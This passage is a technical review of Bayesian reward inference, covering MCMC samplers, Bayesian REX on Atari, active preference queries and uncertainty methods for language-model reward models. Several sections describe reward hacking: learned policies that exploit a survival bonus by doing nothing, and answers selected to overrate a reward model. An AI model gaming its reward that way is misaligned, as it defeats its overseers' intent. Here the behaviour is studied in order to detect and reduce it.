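| PolicyWalk with HMC | 0.80 | 4.18 | 18.44 |
| ValueWalk | 0.20 | 0.71 | 0.77 |

The middle row shows how much each change contributes to the speedup. With 144 states, HMC alone made PolicyWalk about 13 times as fast, and working with values instead of rewards made sampling another 24 times as fast, for a combined 320-fold gain. At these rates, 1,000 effective samples take 68 hours with the original PolicyWalk, five hours with HMC and 13 minutes with ValueWalk. With 9 states, ValueWalk was only about four times as fast as either version of PolicyWalk.

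On the smallest board, Bajgar and colleagues checked whether ValueWalk and PolicyWalk sample the same posterior. They compared the samples for each of the nine rewards separately, using a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which looks for differences between two distributions, and found no differences. This comparison couldn't detect differences in how the rewards vary together.

The rewards in this comparison depend only on the state, so ValueWalk sampled one value per state and not a full table of Q-values. The inverse Bellman step is then

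R(s) = V(s) − γ max_a Σ_s′ T(s′ | s,a) V(s′).

A separate reward for each state-action pair would have required sampling 576 numbers instead of 144 on the largest board. The 24-fold gain also depends on the baseline's planner, and would be smaller against a PolicyWalk program that reused its plans more effectively.

ValueWalk's time barely rises between 36 and 144 states, probably because fixed software overheads dominate at these sizes. With 4 actions that can each lead to any state, an inverse Bellman step takes about 83,000 multiplications for 144 states. That is 16 times as many as for 36 states, but a modern processor still does them in well under a millisecond. The time can't stay this flat as the number of states grows. With 10,000 states, the same step takes 400 million multiplications, or 120,000 if each action has only three possible outcomes.

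A long horizon can still slow sampling after planning is removed. Adding a constant c to every Q-value changes every reward by only (1 − γ)c, so with γ = 0.99 the Q-values can shift together under the prior 100 times as far as the rewards. The difference between the Q-values of two actions in the same state can't vary as widely. With few data, the posterior over Q-values is therefore long and narrow, and HMC needs many leapfrog steps to cross it. These steps offset part of the computation saved by dropping value iteration. Rescaling the variables can reduce their number, since the long directions can be found from the matrix I − γP̄.

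Separate peaks also remain after the change of variables. In the earlier example of a junction with two possible rewards, the Q-values at the junction equal the rewards, so the valley between the peaks is as deep as before.

ValueWalk is much less attractive when the reward has few parameters. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of three features on a board with 144 states. PolicyWalk samples just the three weights. ValueWalk would have to stay on a three-dimensional surface inside a 144-dimensional space, because almost every table of values in that space corresponds to a reward function that no choice of weights can produce. This may be why *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* uses ValueWalk for an environment with a different random reward in every state, but PolicyWalk for one with structured rewards. In those experiments, the learner repeatedly chooses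 which demonstration to request next, and the sampler starts from scratch after each one, so any extra time per sample is added again with every demonstration.

### Continuous states

In a continuous state space, no table can hold a value for every state. Bajgar and colleagues represent the Q-function by a neural network and sample the network's parameters. The likelihood needs only the network's outputs at the demonstrated states. For the prior, the program computes rewards at a chosen set of evaluation points:

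R(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γ × (average of max_a′ Q(s′,a′) over sampled next states s′).

If a model of the environment is available, the program can draw many next states for each point. In the experiments it used only the recorded next state, as AVRIL does. This is exact if the transitions are deterministic. Otherwise, the inferred reward has an error that depends on which next state the expert happened to reach. For example, if an action is equally likely to lead to a state worth 0 or one worth 10, then with γ = 0.9 the inferred reward is 4.5 too high after the bad outcome and 4.5 too low after the good one.

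The tests used three standard control problems: balancing a pole on a cart, swinging up a double pendulum, and landing a simulated spacecraft. The networks were very small, with 8 hidden units for the pole, 16 for the pendulum, and two layers of 24 for the lander. Assuming the usual inputs and one output per action, they have about 60, 160, and 920 parameters. AVRIL's networks have two layers of 64 units, or about 5,000 parameters each for the lander.

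ValueWalk took 5,000 samples on the first two problems and 10,000 on the lander, after a few thousand warm-up steps. Training took 2 to 19 hours on a single graphics card, compared with 1 to 5 minutes for AVRIL, but ValueWalk's policies came close to the expert's with fewer demonstrations. Bajgar and colleagues report R-hat values for the small board but not for these problems, so it is unclear how well the chains mixed.

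This version has no planning problem to solve, but it still takes hours. HMC has to explore a space with one dimension per network parameter, and a network large enough for images would have millions of parameters. The prior, a Gaussian process that makes nearby states have similar rewards, adds about n² operations per step for n evaluation points, after an initial calculation of about n³ operations.

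The prior also becomes less exact. On a finite board, the determinant converts a density over rewards into a density over values. Here the number of evaluation points generally differs from the number of network parameters, so no such determinant exists, and the algorithm omits it. The distribution of its samples therefore depends partly on the design of the network and on which evaluation points the analyst chose. The prior has no direct influence on rewards away from those points. In the experiments, the evaluation points had to come from recorded trajectories, so in regions the trajectories don't cover, the inferred rewards depend mainly on how the network extrapolates.

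## How far does MCMC reach when the data are comparisons?

When people compare trajectories instead of demonstrating a task, computing the likelihood requires no planning. MCMC can then handle tasks where solving a single planning problem takes hours, such as Atari games played from screen images, as long as the chain samples only a small number of weights.

### A likelihood without planning

The two-action example was already a comparison between two complete outcomes. The Bradley–Terry model applies its sigmoid formula to whole trajectories. If R(τ) is the sum of the rewards along trajectory τ, a person prefers τ_j to τ_i with probability

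exp(βR(τ_j)) / (exp(βR(τ_i)) + exp(βR(τ_j))) = sigmoid(β(R(τ_j) − R(τ_i))).

With demonstrations, the learner has to work out what would have followed from each action the expert rejected, so it needs Q∗. A comparison includes both alternatives, so the learner only adds up two returns and doesn't need the transition probabilities.

The posterior also has a simpler shape. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, and Φ(τ) is the list of feature totals along τ, the log-likelihood of one answer is ln sigmoid(β w·(Φ(τ_j) − Φ(τ_i))), which is concave in the weights w. With a log-concave prior, the posterior has no separate peaks and no kinks from changes of policy.

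A comparison contains less information than a demonstration, because it is evidence against only one alternative, while a demonstrated action is evidence against all of them. Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, measured the difference on 100 random 6-by-6 grids with four features. Two optimal demonstrations gave Bayesian IRL an average policy loss of 0.044, and two ranked random trajectories gave their own method a loss of 1.779. With 20 of each, the losses were 0.009 and 0.006 respectively. Twenty ranked trajectories contain 190 pairs, so the shortage of information disappears quickly if people can rank whole sets.

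### Bayesian REX

Brown and colleagues call their method Bayesian Reward Extrapolation, or Bayesian REX. It works as follows.

1. Train a neural network on the ranked demonstrations. The network learns to predict the rankings, and also learns four auxiliary tasks, such as predicting which action came between two frames.

2. Freeze all but the last layer. The 64 outputs of the layer below it become the features φ(s), and the reward is w·φ(s).

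3. Run every demonstration through the network once and store its feature totals Φ(τ).

4. Run Metropolis–Hastings on w. Each proposal adds Gaussian noise to all 64 weights and rescales them to a length of 1. The density of a proposal depends only on the angle between the old and new weights, so the proposals are symmetric.

Once the totals are stored, evaluating a proposal for 12 demonstrations takes about 12 × 64 = 768 multiplications, however large the network is. Brown and colleagues drew 100,000 samples in about five minutes on a laptop. With standard Bayesian IRL, each sample would have required more than ten hours of reinforcement learning on a graphics card, so 100,000 samples would have taken over a century.

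Their prior requires the lowest-ranked demonstration to have a non-negative return. (The printed formula tests whether an exponential is negative, which never happens, but the text gives the intended rule.) This restriction affects the posterior, for example by excluding any reward function that is negative at every step. They argue that it only shifts the rewards, because the likelihood is unaffected, but adding a constant to every step's reward changes the difference between two returns if the trajectories have different lengths, as Atari games do.

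Each run had 200,000 steps. Discarding the first 5,000 as burn-in and keeping every 20th sample after that leaves 9,750 samples, but the effective sample size is far smaller. The 12 demonstrations form 66 pairs, and the differences between their feature totals span at most 11 dimensions, so the likelihood leaves at least 53 of the 64 directions free. In four of the five games, the proposal noise had a standard deviation of 0.005 per weight, so a typical step was about 0.04 long on the unit sphere. Even if the chain accepted every proposal, 195,000 such steps would give only about 80 effective samples of a weight in a free direction. Brown and colleagues list rapid mixing among the assumptions behind their safety bounds, but they report no R-hat or effective sample size.

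They then trained game-playing policies on the posterior mean reward and on the reward with the highest posterior density. The table compares their average scores with those of T-REX, an earlier method that fits a single reward function to the same rankings.

| Game | Best demonstration | Posterior mean | Highest point | T-REX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 5,505 | 5,870 | 3,336 |
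| Breakout | 32 | 391 | 393 | 221 |
| Enduro | 84 | 488 | 135 | 587 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 735 | 606 | 747 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,119 | 961 | 1,033 |

Policies trained on the posterior mean beat the best demonstration in every game and T-REX in three of the five. The mean did much better than the posterior's highest point in Enduro and slightly worse in two games, so these results give little support to Choi and Kim's preference for the highest point. (Two tables in the appendix swap these columns, but a separate evaluation of the Enduro policies supports the order used here.) The rankings came from the true game scores, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method works when people make mistakes in ranking.

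### Policies that exploit the learned reward

A learned reward often includes a small bonus for staying alive, and a policy that does nothing can exploit it by surviving for a very long time. Brown and colleagues tested whether the posterior can be used to detect this. Because the reward is linear in w, they could compute a policy's expected return under every posterior sample from its average feature totals alone. For each policy, they compared the mean of these returns with the 5th percentile, a pessimistic estimate. The reference policies A to D were checkpoints from training on the true score, with D the most trained.

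| Game | Policy | Mean return | 5th percentile | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | D | 57.6 | 31.5 | 2,587 |
| Beam Rider | Does nothing | 102.5 | −1,557.1 | 0 |
| Breakout | D | 13.9 | 6.2 | 41 |
| Breakout | Does nothing | 41.2 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Seaquest | D | 55.8 | 25.3 | 888 |
| Seaquest | Does nothing | 2,471.6 | 842.5 | 0 |

The test worked in Beam Rider, where doing nothing scores well by the mean but very poorly by the 5th percentile. In Breakout, doing nothing scores below D by the 5th percentile but still above A. The 5th percentile is also −370 for a policy with a true score of 401, because that policy hits layers of bricks that no demonstration reached.

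The test failed in Seaquest because the posterior mean reward measured little more than how long play lasted. Policy D has a mean return of 55.8 over about 2,265 steps, and doing nothing has a mean return of 2,471.6 over 99,994 steps, which is 0.025 per step in both cases. The 5th percentile couldn't reveal the problem because nearly all the samples rewarded survival too.

More data corrected both failures. After Brown and colleagues added one ranked segment of doing nothing in Seaquest, the 5th percentile for doing nothing fell to −578. In Breakout, they added one game from each of the two misjudged policies, and the 5th percentiles changed to −13.5 for doing nothing and 289 for the good policy. But someone has to suspect a particular exploit before ranking an example of it.

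A further test in Beam Rider compared the first 2,000 steps of a policy trained on the true score with those of a policy trained on the learned reward. The first policy had the higher true score (2,135 against 649) but the lower 5th percentile (19.5 against 38.1), so the pessimistic estimate ranked the two policies in the wrong order. Pessimistic estimates are most needed for policies trained on a learned reward, because training favors whatever that reward overrates.

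Brown and colleagues also tried two substitutes for MCMC. One was dropout, which switches off random weights in the last layer to imitate posterior samples. With dropout, the do-nothing policy had a higher 5th percentile than any of A to D in Breakout, Enduro and Seaquest. The other was an ensemble of five networks trained from different random starts. With the ensemble, the do-nothing policy had a lower 5th percentile than all of A to D in every game, including Seaquest, where MCMC had failed. But the ensemble also ranked D below A in three games, so it did not rank ordinary policies reliably. The Breakout results are not directly comparable, because the do-nothing games lasted 7,000 steps in the MCMC test and 99,994 in the others.

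### What the frozen layers leave out

The chain samples 64 weights and holds roughly 150,000 others fixed. In effect, the posterior assigns probability 1 to a single set of features. If those features don't distinguish shooting an enemy from flying past it, every sampled reward function scores the two the same, and the spread of the samples does not show that a feature is missing. Brown and colleagues leave detecting missing features to future work.

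The same 12 demonstrations are also used both to train the features and to compute the posterior. Training shapes the features so that some choice of weights easily reproduces the rankings. This agreement then counts as new evidence in the posterior, which probably makes the posterior too narrow in the directions that the rankings constrain. Using separate demonstrations for the two stages would avoid the double counting, but would leave very few for each.

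### Choosing which pair to show

When a person can answer questions, posterior samples can help choose the most useful comparison. Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, generate pairs of trajectories so that each answer should remove as much as possible of the remaining distribution over weights. They prove a bound on the number of questions needed and test the method on simulated driving and with real users.

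Bıyık and Sadigh (2018), in *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, build on that method, using three to six hand-made features in their simulated driving, game and robot tasks. After new answers, an adaptive Metropolis sampler, which adjusts its proposals to the spread of earlier samples, draws 1,000 weight vectors of length at most 1. The program then looks for the pair of trajectories that maximises

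min(E[1 − p(first preferred | w)], E[1 − p(second preferred | w)]),

where the averages are over the samples. Choosing one question at a time took 79 to 189 seconds per question, too long for a person to wait. Choosing ten at once took about 4 to 6 seconds per question. Part of the saving comes from picking pairs from a stored set of 500,000 instead of searching all possible trajectories. In the user study, ten people answered 150 questions for each of two tasks, both with four features. About 70 answers were enough for sensible driving, and about 100 for a robot that tosses a ball.

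To speed up the sampling, Bıyık and Sadigh replace the Bradley–Terry probability with min(1, exp(w·ψ)), where ψ is the difference in feature totals between the preferred trajectory and the other one. The probabilities of the two possible answers then no longer add to 1. Weights of zero, which mean no preference, get the maximum likelihood whatever the person answers. The error resembles that of leaving out the softmax denominators, but it does less harm because the formula still penalises weights that contradict the answers. Their accuracy measure uses only the direction of the mean weights, so it wouldn't reveal an error in the weights' length or spread.

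The volume criterion is also flawed, because it can give a useless question the highest possible score. With exact Bradley–Terry probabilities that score is 1/2, and a pair of identical trajectories reaches it because every weight vector predicts an even split. *APReL* (2021), a software library for active reward learning, notes that the criterion often produces very similar trajectories. An alternative is mutual information, the expected reduction in uncertainty about w, which is zero for an identical pair. In simulations with random reward functions, *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) found that using mutual information led to faster learning and fewer wrong answers early on. Choosing questions one at a time still takes a lot of computation, because each requires another sampling run and another optimisation, so *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions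 from Human Preferences* (2024) uses mutual information but chooses questions in batches.

Demonstrations can reduce the number of comparison questions needed. *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (2019) uses them to form a rough distribution over rewards, then refines it with comparisons. Its model of demonstrations assigns probabilities to whole trajectories, so it again requires a normalising constant over trajectories.

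The same approach extends to language models if the unknown has few parameters. *Comparison-based Active Preference Learning for Multi-dimensional Personalization* (2024) runs Metropolis–Hastings over a short vector describing how much a user cares about each of several qualities. It draws every proposal uniformly from the permitted range, which works only when the vector has few entries.

### A chain over a whole language model

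Developers commonly train language models on human preferences with a reward model, which is usually a language model that outputs one number for a prompt and an answer. Annotators choose the better of two answers, and training finds the reward model weights that best predict their choices under the Bradley–Terry formula. Sampling the weights with MCMC instead would require no planning, but each likelihood evaluation would have to run the network on the whole data set.

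A chain of 200,000 steps, the length used in Bayesian REX, would need 200,000 × 100,000 = 2 × 10^10 comparison evaluations on a dataset of 100,000 comparisons, or 4 × 10^10 scored answers. For a model with 8 billion weights and 500 tokens per prompt and answer, that is about 3 × 10^23 arithmetic operations. A thousand accelerators that each sustain 4 × 10^14 operations per second would take about nine days. A pass through the data takes roughly three times as much computation in ordinary training as in scoring, so the chain would use as much computation as about 67,000 training passes.

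A large developer could run a chain for nine days, but the 200,000 steps completed in that time are far too few. At the idealised rates given earlier, a random walk would need on the order of 40,000 such runs to produce one nearly independent sample of 8 billion weights. HMC would need about 300 steps, each with a gradient over the full data set, but the posterior of a large network is far from ideal because it is very wide in some directions and narrow in others.

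Freezing all but the last layer makes sampling practical again. The program can store the feature difference for each comparison, so if the last layer has 4,096 inputs, a proposal takes about 4 × 10^8 multiplications. A single accelerator could complete 200,000 steps in minutes. The posterior over the last layer is log-concave and smooth, so HMC should work well. But as in Bayesian REX, the samples would not reflect uncertainty about the features.

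### Sampling with minibatches

Stochastic-gradient Langevin dynamics avoids reading the whole data set at every step. *Low-Precision Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics* (2022) gives the update as

θ ← θ − α g(θ) + √(2α) ξ,

where θ is the list of weights, α the step size and ξ standard Gaussian noise. The vector g is an estimate of the gradient of −ln[p(D | θ) p(θ)], computed from a random minibatch of s comparisons and scaled up to represent all n. Apart from the added noise, this is ordinary network training.

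The method introduces two errors. The first comes from the finite step size α. A Langevin step of finite size needs an accept/reject test to be exact, and *Entropy-SGD* (2016) points out that the test would again require the whole data set. Omitting the test is valid only as α goes to zero. The second error comes from the minibatch, which adds noise that spreads the samples too widely. The variance of this noise is proportional to α², and that of the intended noise to α, so the intended noise dominates when α is small. *Stochastic gradient method with accelerated stochastic dynamics* (2015) describes how the process then approaches Langevin dynamics with the exact gradient.

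A rough calculation shows how small the step size α has to be. Suppose the posterior is Gaussian with variance 1/h in some direction and the Bradley–Terry model is correct. Minibatch noise then multiplies the variance of the samples by about 1 + αhn/(2s). With 100,000 comparisons and minibatches of 100, keeping the increase in variance below 10% requires αh to be at most 0.0002. At that step size, one effective sample takes about 10,000 steps, or ten passes through the data. Making the step size ten times as large makes sampling ten times as fast but doubles the variance.

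Ten passes per sample would be practical, but the estimate assumes that all directions are equally wide. The narrowest direction limits α, so a direction 10 times as wide takes 100 times as many steps, or 1,000 passes per effective sample. A direction 100 times as wide takes 100,000 passes. *On Last-Layer Algorithms for Classification* (2020) applies the method only to the last layer of a classifier, with a constant learning rate. This makes each step much faster but does not remove the bias from the step size.

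### Gaussian posteriors and ensembles

Recent work on uncertainty in language-model reward models mostly uses Gaussian approximations and ensembles. The Laplace approximation is the Gaussian fitted around the posterior's highest point, here the trained weights. For a last layer with weights w, its inverse covariance is the curvature matrix

H = Σ σ′(Δr) (z⁺ − z⁻)(z⁺ − z⁻)ᵀ + λI,

where z⁺ and z⁻ are the features of the preferred and rejected answers, Δr is the difference in their rewards, σ′ is the slope of the sigmoid and λ is the precision of the prior. The standard deviation of an answer's reward is √(zᵀH⁻¹z). *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) applies this to about 512 weights on top of a frozen language model, and uses the result to choose which comparisons to request.

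A Gaussian can also cover some uncertainty about the features. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) fine-tunes a network by adding the product of two thin matrices to each of several frozen weight matrices. *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Yang, Robeyns and colleagues, 2024) applies the Laplace approximation to these added weights. For ten million such weights, the full curvature matrix would have 10^14 entries, so implementations use a compressed form, which *Bayesian Adaptation Gym* (2026) describes as a Kronecker factorisation.

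Yang and colleagues trained a reward model with 70 million weights on preferences generated by a 7-billion-weight model, which stood in for human judgement. For each of 1,000 prompts, they sampled 12,500 answers and selected the one to which the small model gave the highest reward. As the number of candidates grew, the selected answers eventually became worse according to the large model. Subtracting a multiple of its standard deviation or variance from each reward reduced this effect considerably. An ensemble of reward models also helped. The experiment shows that the approximate uncertainty is useful for selecting answers, but it does not show how close that uncertainty is to the true posterior.

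Subtracting a penalty is essential because each answer's average reward under a Gaussian posterior for the last layer equals its reward under the trained weights. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) shows that replacing each answer's advantage (its reward relative to the group average) with the advantage's posterior mean gives the ordinary training update. This is the language-model version of the result that the mean reward is enough to choose a policy when the goal is average performance.

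*RewardUQ* (2026) compares four methods: ensembles of small networks on frozen features, ensembles of LoRA adapters, dropout, and a last-layer Laplace approximation. The training sets had about 62,000 to 273,000 comparisons. The models had 0.6 to 32 billion weights, but LoRA ensembles and dropout were tested only up to 4 billion because of the computation they required. The Laplace approximation scored highest in most settings but scored below the small-network ensemble on one training set.

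The starting model mattered more than the method. The two methods that use frozen features did well when the starting model had already been tuned on about 26 million preference pairs, but with a general-purpose model they did worse than the two methods that also adjust the features. This fits the objection to freezing layers in Bayesian REX, that poor features limit the quality of a posterior over the last layer.

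The Laplace version in *RewardUQ* also leaves out the factors σ′(Δr) to update H without recomputing the whole sum. These factors are at most 1/4, so in directions that the data determine well, the standard deviations are too small by a factor of at least two. Scaling the confidence bounds can correct a uniform error, but this error varies between directions because σ′ is much smaller for comparisons with a large predicted reward difference.

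None of the four methods is MCMC, and *RewardUQ* evaluates them by how well they predict held-out preferences, so its scores can't show which is closest to the exact posterior. A long HMC run on the stored features could provide a reference posterior for the last-layer Laplace approximation.

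## What is gained and lost when another method replaces MCMC?

Most alternatives to MCMC replace sampling with optimisation, which can take minutes where a chain takes hours. Some return only the most probable reward function, and others fit a simple distribution to the posterior. How much the lost accuracy matters depends on how the result is used. The posterior mean is enough to find a policy that does well on average, whereas performance bounds and cautious policies depend on the tails. Choosing which questions to ask during learning also requires information about how the uncertainties in different states are related.

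### Keeping only the most probable reward

Maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimation keeps only the highest point of the posterior. Choi and Kim find this point by gradient ascent. They solve the planning problem for a starting reward function, compute the gradient of the posterior, take a step uphill and repeat. They store each optimal policy they find with the linear inequalities that define the rewards under which it is optimal. If a later reward function satisfies the same inequalities, they reuse the policy and its gradient. This reuse made the search 1.5 to 4.2 times as fast.

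MCMC took much longer than the other method to converge on a 24-by-24 grid, and the gap widened as the number of reward weights rose from 36 to 144. The table compares the value lost by each method's policies, averaged over ten data sets.

| Grid and number of weights | Posterior mean, Gaussian prior | MAP, Gaussian prior | Posterior mean, uniform prior | MAP, uniform prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
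| 24 × 24, 36 weights | 2.21 | 0.16 | 1.38 | 0.13 |
| 24 × 24, 144 weights | 0.54 | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| 32 × 32, 64 weights | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.35 | 1.63 |
| 32 × 32, 256 weights | 0.90 | 0.77 | 2.24 | 1.34 |

Choi and Kim describe MAP as consistently better in both lost value and weight error. This is true with the Gaussian prior, but with the uniform prior, MAP lost more value in one of the four settings and had larger weight errors in all four.

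The Gaussian results are also hard to interpret. Choi and Kim drew the true weights from that same Gaussian. If the likelihood were also correct, the optimal policy for the exact posterior mean would have the lowest expected loss. A loss of 2.21 with 36 weights, against 0.54 with 144, therefore suggests that the chain had not converged or that the Boltzmann formula fitted the expert badly.

In a car-racing task with 3,150 states and five weights, an expert who liked speed reached the goal in 20.4 steps on average, compared with 24.8 for the MAP policy and 33.0 for the posterior-mean policy. But the prior was centred on the true values of four of the five weights and was only 0.1 away from the fifth. Its peak was therefore almost exactly at the true weights, which helps a method like MAP that looks for a peak.

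MAP estimation discards all information about uncertainty. In the two-action example, it returns r1 = −1 and r2 = 1 without showing the 22% chance that action 2 is not the better one. In the junction example, it returns one of two equally high peaks, depending on the starting point.

The highest peak can also depend on the choice of variables. A density over Q-values differs from a density over rewards by a factor, the determinant that ValueWalk computes. In the earlier example of staying or leaving, this determinant lowers any peak where staying is better tenfold relative to one where leaving is better. Posterior probabilities and means don't depend on the choice of variables.

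### Independent Gaussians and a single Q-function

Variational inference keeps a distribution, but a simple one. It chooses a family of distributions q(R) and looks for the member with the smallest KL divergence from q to the posterior. This is equivalent to maximising

E_q[ln p(D | R)] − KL(q(R) ‖ p(R)),

which is called the evidence lower bound. The first term favours rewards that explain the data, and the second keeps q close to the prior. The bound equals ln p(D) minus the divergence between q and the posterior, so the optimiser can reduce that divergence without knowing the evidence.

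The choice of family limits the accuracy. In the earlier example of 60 choices out of 100, the posterior is long and narrow because the data determine r2 − r1 to within 0.2, but each reward alone has a standard deviation of about 7. The best fit with two independent Gaussians gives each reward a standard deviation of 0.2, which is 35 times too small. Wider independent Gaussians would put most of their probability outside the narrow band, which this KL divergence penalises heavily. The fit still gets the difference between the rewards roughly right, with a standard deviation of 0.28.

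Chan and van der Schaar (2021), in *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, applied variational inference to rewards in a method called AVRIL. One neural network takes a state, or a state and an action, and returns the mean and variance of a Gaussian for its reward. A second network returns a single Q-value for each action. Training maximises the following sum over the observed transitions from (s,a) to (s′,a′):

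Σ [ ln p(a | s,Q) − KL(q(R(s,a)) ‖ p(R(s,a))) + λ ln q(Q(s,a) − γ Q(s′,a′)) ].

The first term is the Boltzmann log-likelihood, computed from the second network. The last term links the two networks by requiring the reward that the Q-values imply for each transition to be probable under the reward distribution, and λ sets how strict this requirement is. AVRIL solves no planning problem and needs no transition probabilities, so it can learn from recordings alone.

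Chan and van der Schaar call this step "theoretically suspect", because one Q-function cannot be right for a whole distribution of rewards. *X-KD* (2026) similarly points out that the likelihood term doesn't depend on the reward, which is inconsistent with the evidence lower bound. The data affect the rewards only through the λ term.

This affects AVRIL's uncertainty estimates in two ways. First, recording every demonstration twice doubles the whole sum, so the best fit stays the same, whereas a true posterior would narrow. Second, the width of the fitted distribution depends on λ. With a standard normal prior and an implied reward of zero, the fitted variance is 1 − λ for λ below 1, however many demonstrations there are. At λ = 1 the variance reaches zero, and AVRIL returns a single reward.

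Bajgar and colleagues observed this sensitivity on a 3-by-3 board where the posterior standard deviations should have been between 40 and 64. At λ = 0.1, AVRIL's distribution was essentially the prior. At λ = 0.2, the standard deviation was below 0.2 in five of the nine states, and at λ = 0.5 it was below 0.001 in eight. The collapse may begin before λ = 1 because the five actions in a state share one reward and each adds a λ term. If the KL term counted only once per state, the threshold would be 0.2.

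AVRIL's policies have been tested much more thoroughly than its posteriors. Chan and van der Schaar trained it on intensive-care records to predict whether doctors would ventilate a patient and, in a harder version, whether they would also give antibiotics. It had the highest accuracy and average precision of the methods tested on both tasks. These tests used the policy from the Q-network and didn't measure the reward distribution. On a small grid, they showed that the posterior's standard deviation was largest where the expert had rarely been, but they didn't compare the posterior with MCMC samples. *X-KD* has since adapted AVRIL to training one language model on the outputs of another, and *Approximated Variational Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Alignment* (2024) uses it for alignment.

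### A likelihood from experts with known rewards

Mandyam, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Kernel Density Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replace the planning problem and keep the sampler. Their method, KD-BIRL, requires demonstrations from several training tasks whose rewards are already known. For example, a clinician's notes may state the aim of a treatment. The likelihood of a new observation is then a weighted average over the m training observations:

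p̂(s,a | R) = Σ_j K(distance from (s,a) to (s_j,a_j)) K′(distance from R to R_j) / Σ_l K′(distance from R to R_l).

K and K′ are bell-shaped functions, so training tasks with rewards close to R get the most weight. The likelihood is high if experts with similar rewards often took similar actions in similar states. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo samples the resulting posterior without computing any Q-values.

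Mandyam and colleagues prove that this posterior concentrates on rewards that produce the expert's behaviour if both data sets grow without limit and the training rewards cover the whole space. They call this the first such guarantee for Bayesian IRL. Covering the space is the difficult part because the number of training tasks needed grows exponentially with the number of unknown rewards.

With few training tasks, this likelihood does not change along most directions of R. It uses a weighted average of the training experts' behaviour, and with Gaussian kernels, the ratio of any two weights depends on R only through one linear combination of its entries. With J different training rewards, the data can therefore inform at most J − 1 directions.

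In a 2-by-2 grid with two training rewards, the only informed direction is r1 − r2, but Mandyam and colleagues report samples concentrated near the true reward in all four states, closer to it than samples from PolicyWalk or AVRIL. The published formula can't produce this concentration, so it must come from something else, such as the prior, an unconverged chain or a difference between the code and the formula. On a 5-by-5 grid with three training rewards, the posterior mean led to the right corner but was wrong in several other states.

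The formula estimates how often an expert visits a state as well as what the expert does there. If the new expert starts from different places than the training experts did, the method treats the difference as evidence about the reward.

KD-BIRL suits problems with a few reward weights and several known example rewards. In a simulated sepsis task, Mandyam and colleagues compressed 46 patient measurements and the treatment into three features and used four training rewards, enough to inform all three weights. With fewer than 1,000 observations of the new expert, rewards drawn from KD-BIRL's posterior gave policies that lost less value than those from AVRIL's posterior. AVRIL did not use the training tasks in the main comparison. In a second version, its prior used them, but only through one mean and one variance shared by all rewards.

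### A joint Gaussian over Q-values

*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar et al.) introduces QVIRL, which, like ValueWalk, derives rewards from Q-values. QVIRL fits a Gaussian distribution over the Q-values by gradient descent instead of running a Markov chain.

1. A neural network takes a state and an action and returns the mean and standard deviation of the optimal Q-value, along with a short list of numbers called an embedding.

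2. The distance between two embeddings determines the correlation between the two Q-values. Together these outputs define a joint Gaussian over any set of Q-values.

3. The program computes the average Boltzmann probability of each observed action under this Gaussian.

4. It derives the distribution of the rewards from the inverse Bellman equation and computes its KL divergence from the prior.

5. It adjusts the network to raise the sum of the log probabilities minus the divergence.

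The correlations are essential because the likelihood constrains only differences between Q-values in the same state, and the Bellman equation links the Q-values along a path.

Step 4 needs the distribution of the best Q-value in the next state, which QVIRL approximates by a method that Charles Clark published in 1961. For two variables with means μ1 and μ2, the exact mean of the maximum is

μ1 Φ(ν) + μ2 Φ(−ν) + ω φ(ν), with ν = (μ1 − μ2)/ω,

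where ω is the standard deviation of their difference, and φ and Φ are the standard normal density and its cumulative distribution. The variance has a similar formula. The program replaces the maximum by a Gaussian with this mean and variance, then takes the maximum of that Gaussian and the third action's Q-value, and so on.

A simpler option, max-mean, approximates the distribution of the maximum Q-value with that of the action with the highest mean. If two actions have independent, normally distributed Q-values with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, their maximum has a mean of 0.56, but max-mean gives 0. With γ = 0.9, this makes the reward derived for the previous step too high by 0.51. The error disappears when one action is clearly the best. On a 3-by-3 board, max-mean distorted the rewards of only two states.

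Step 3 requires the average of a softmax over Gaussian Q-values. QVIRL approximates it by

p(a | s) ≈ 1 / Σ_a′ exp(−β(μ_a − μ_a′) / √(1 + 3β²v_aa′/π²)),

where v_aa′ is the variance of the difference between the two Q-values. Uncertainty thus moves the probabilities towards an even split. With β = 1, a mean difference of 2 and a variance of 2, the formula gives the better action a probability of 0.83. The exact average is 0.82, and ignoring the uncertainty would give 0.88.

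QVIRL also makes a less visible approximation in its objective. The evidence lower bound averages the log of each probability over q, whereas QVIRL takes the log of the average, so its best fit is not the posterior even with an unrestricted family of distributions. In the two-action example with nine reward functions, this objective would give a probability of 0.066 that action 1 is better, about three times the correct 0.021. The error makes the distribution too wide, whereas variational methods usually make it too narrow.

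### How close are the approximations?

Bajgar and colleagues tested QVIRL and AVRIL on 100 random 8-by-8 grids, using 5,000 ValueWalk samples per grid as the reference posterior. The expert gave five demonstrations of five steps each. They gave AVRIL two advantages over its original version by supplying the known transition probabilities and tuning λ to best match ValueWalk on ten separate grids.

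| Measure | ValueWalk | QVIRL | AVRIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| True rewards inside the 90% credible interval | 88.8% | 90.1% | 52.1% |
| Expert's action probabilities inside the 90% interval | 91.0% | 91.3% | 72.7% |
| Log density of the true reward | −2.43 | −2.44 | −7.57 |
| Distance from ValueWalk's reward distribution | 0 | 0.49 | 1.70 |
| Distance from ValueWalk's predicted policy | 0 | 0.21 | 0.25 |

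The first distance is how far, on average, probability would have to move along the reward scale. The second is the total variation distance, the largest difference in the probability of any set of actions.

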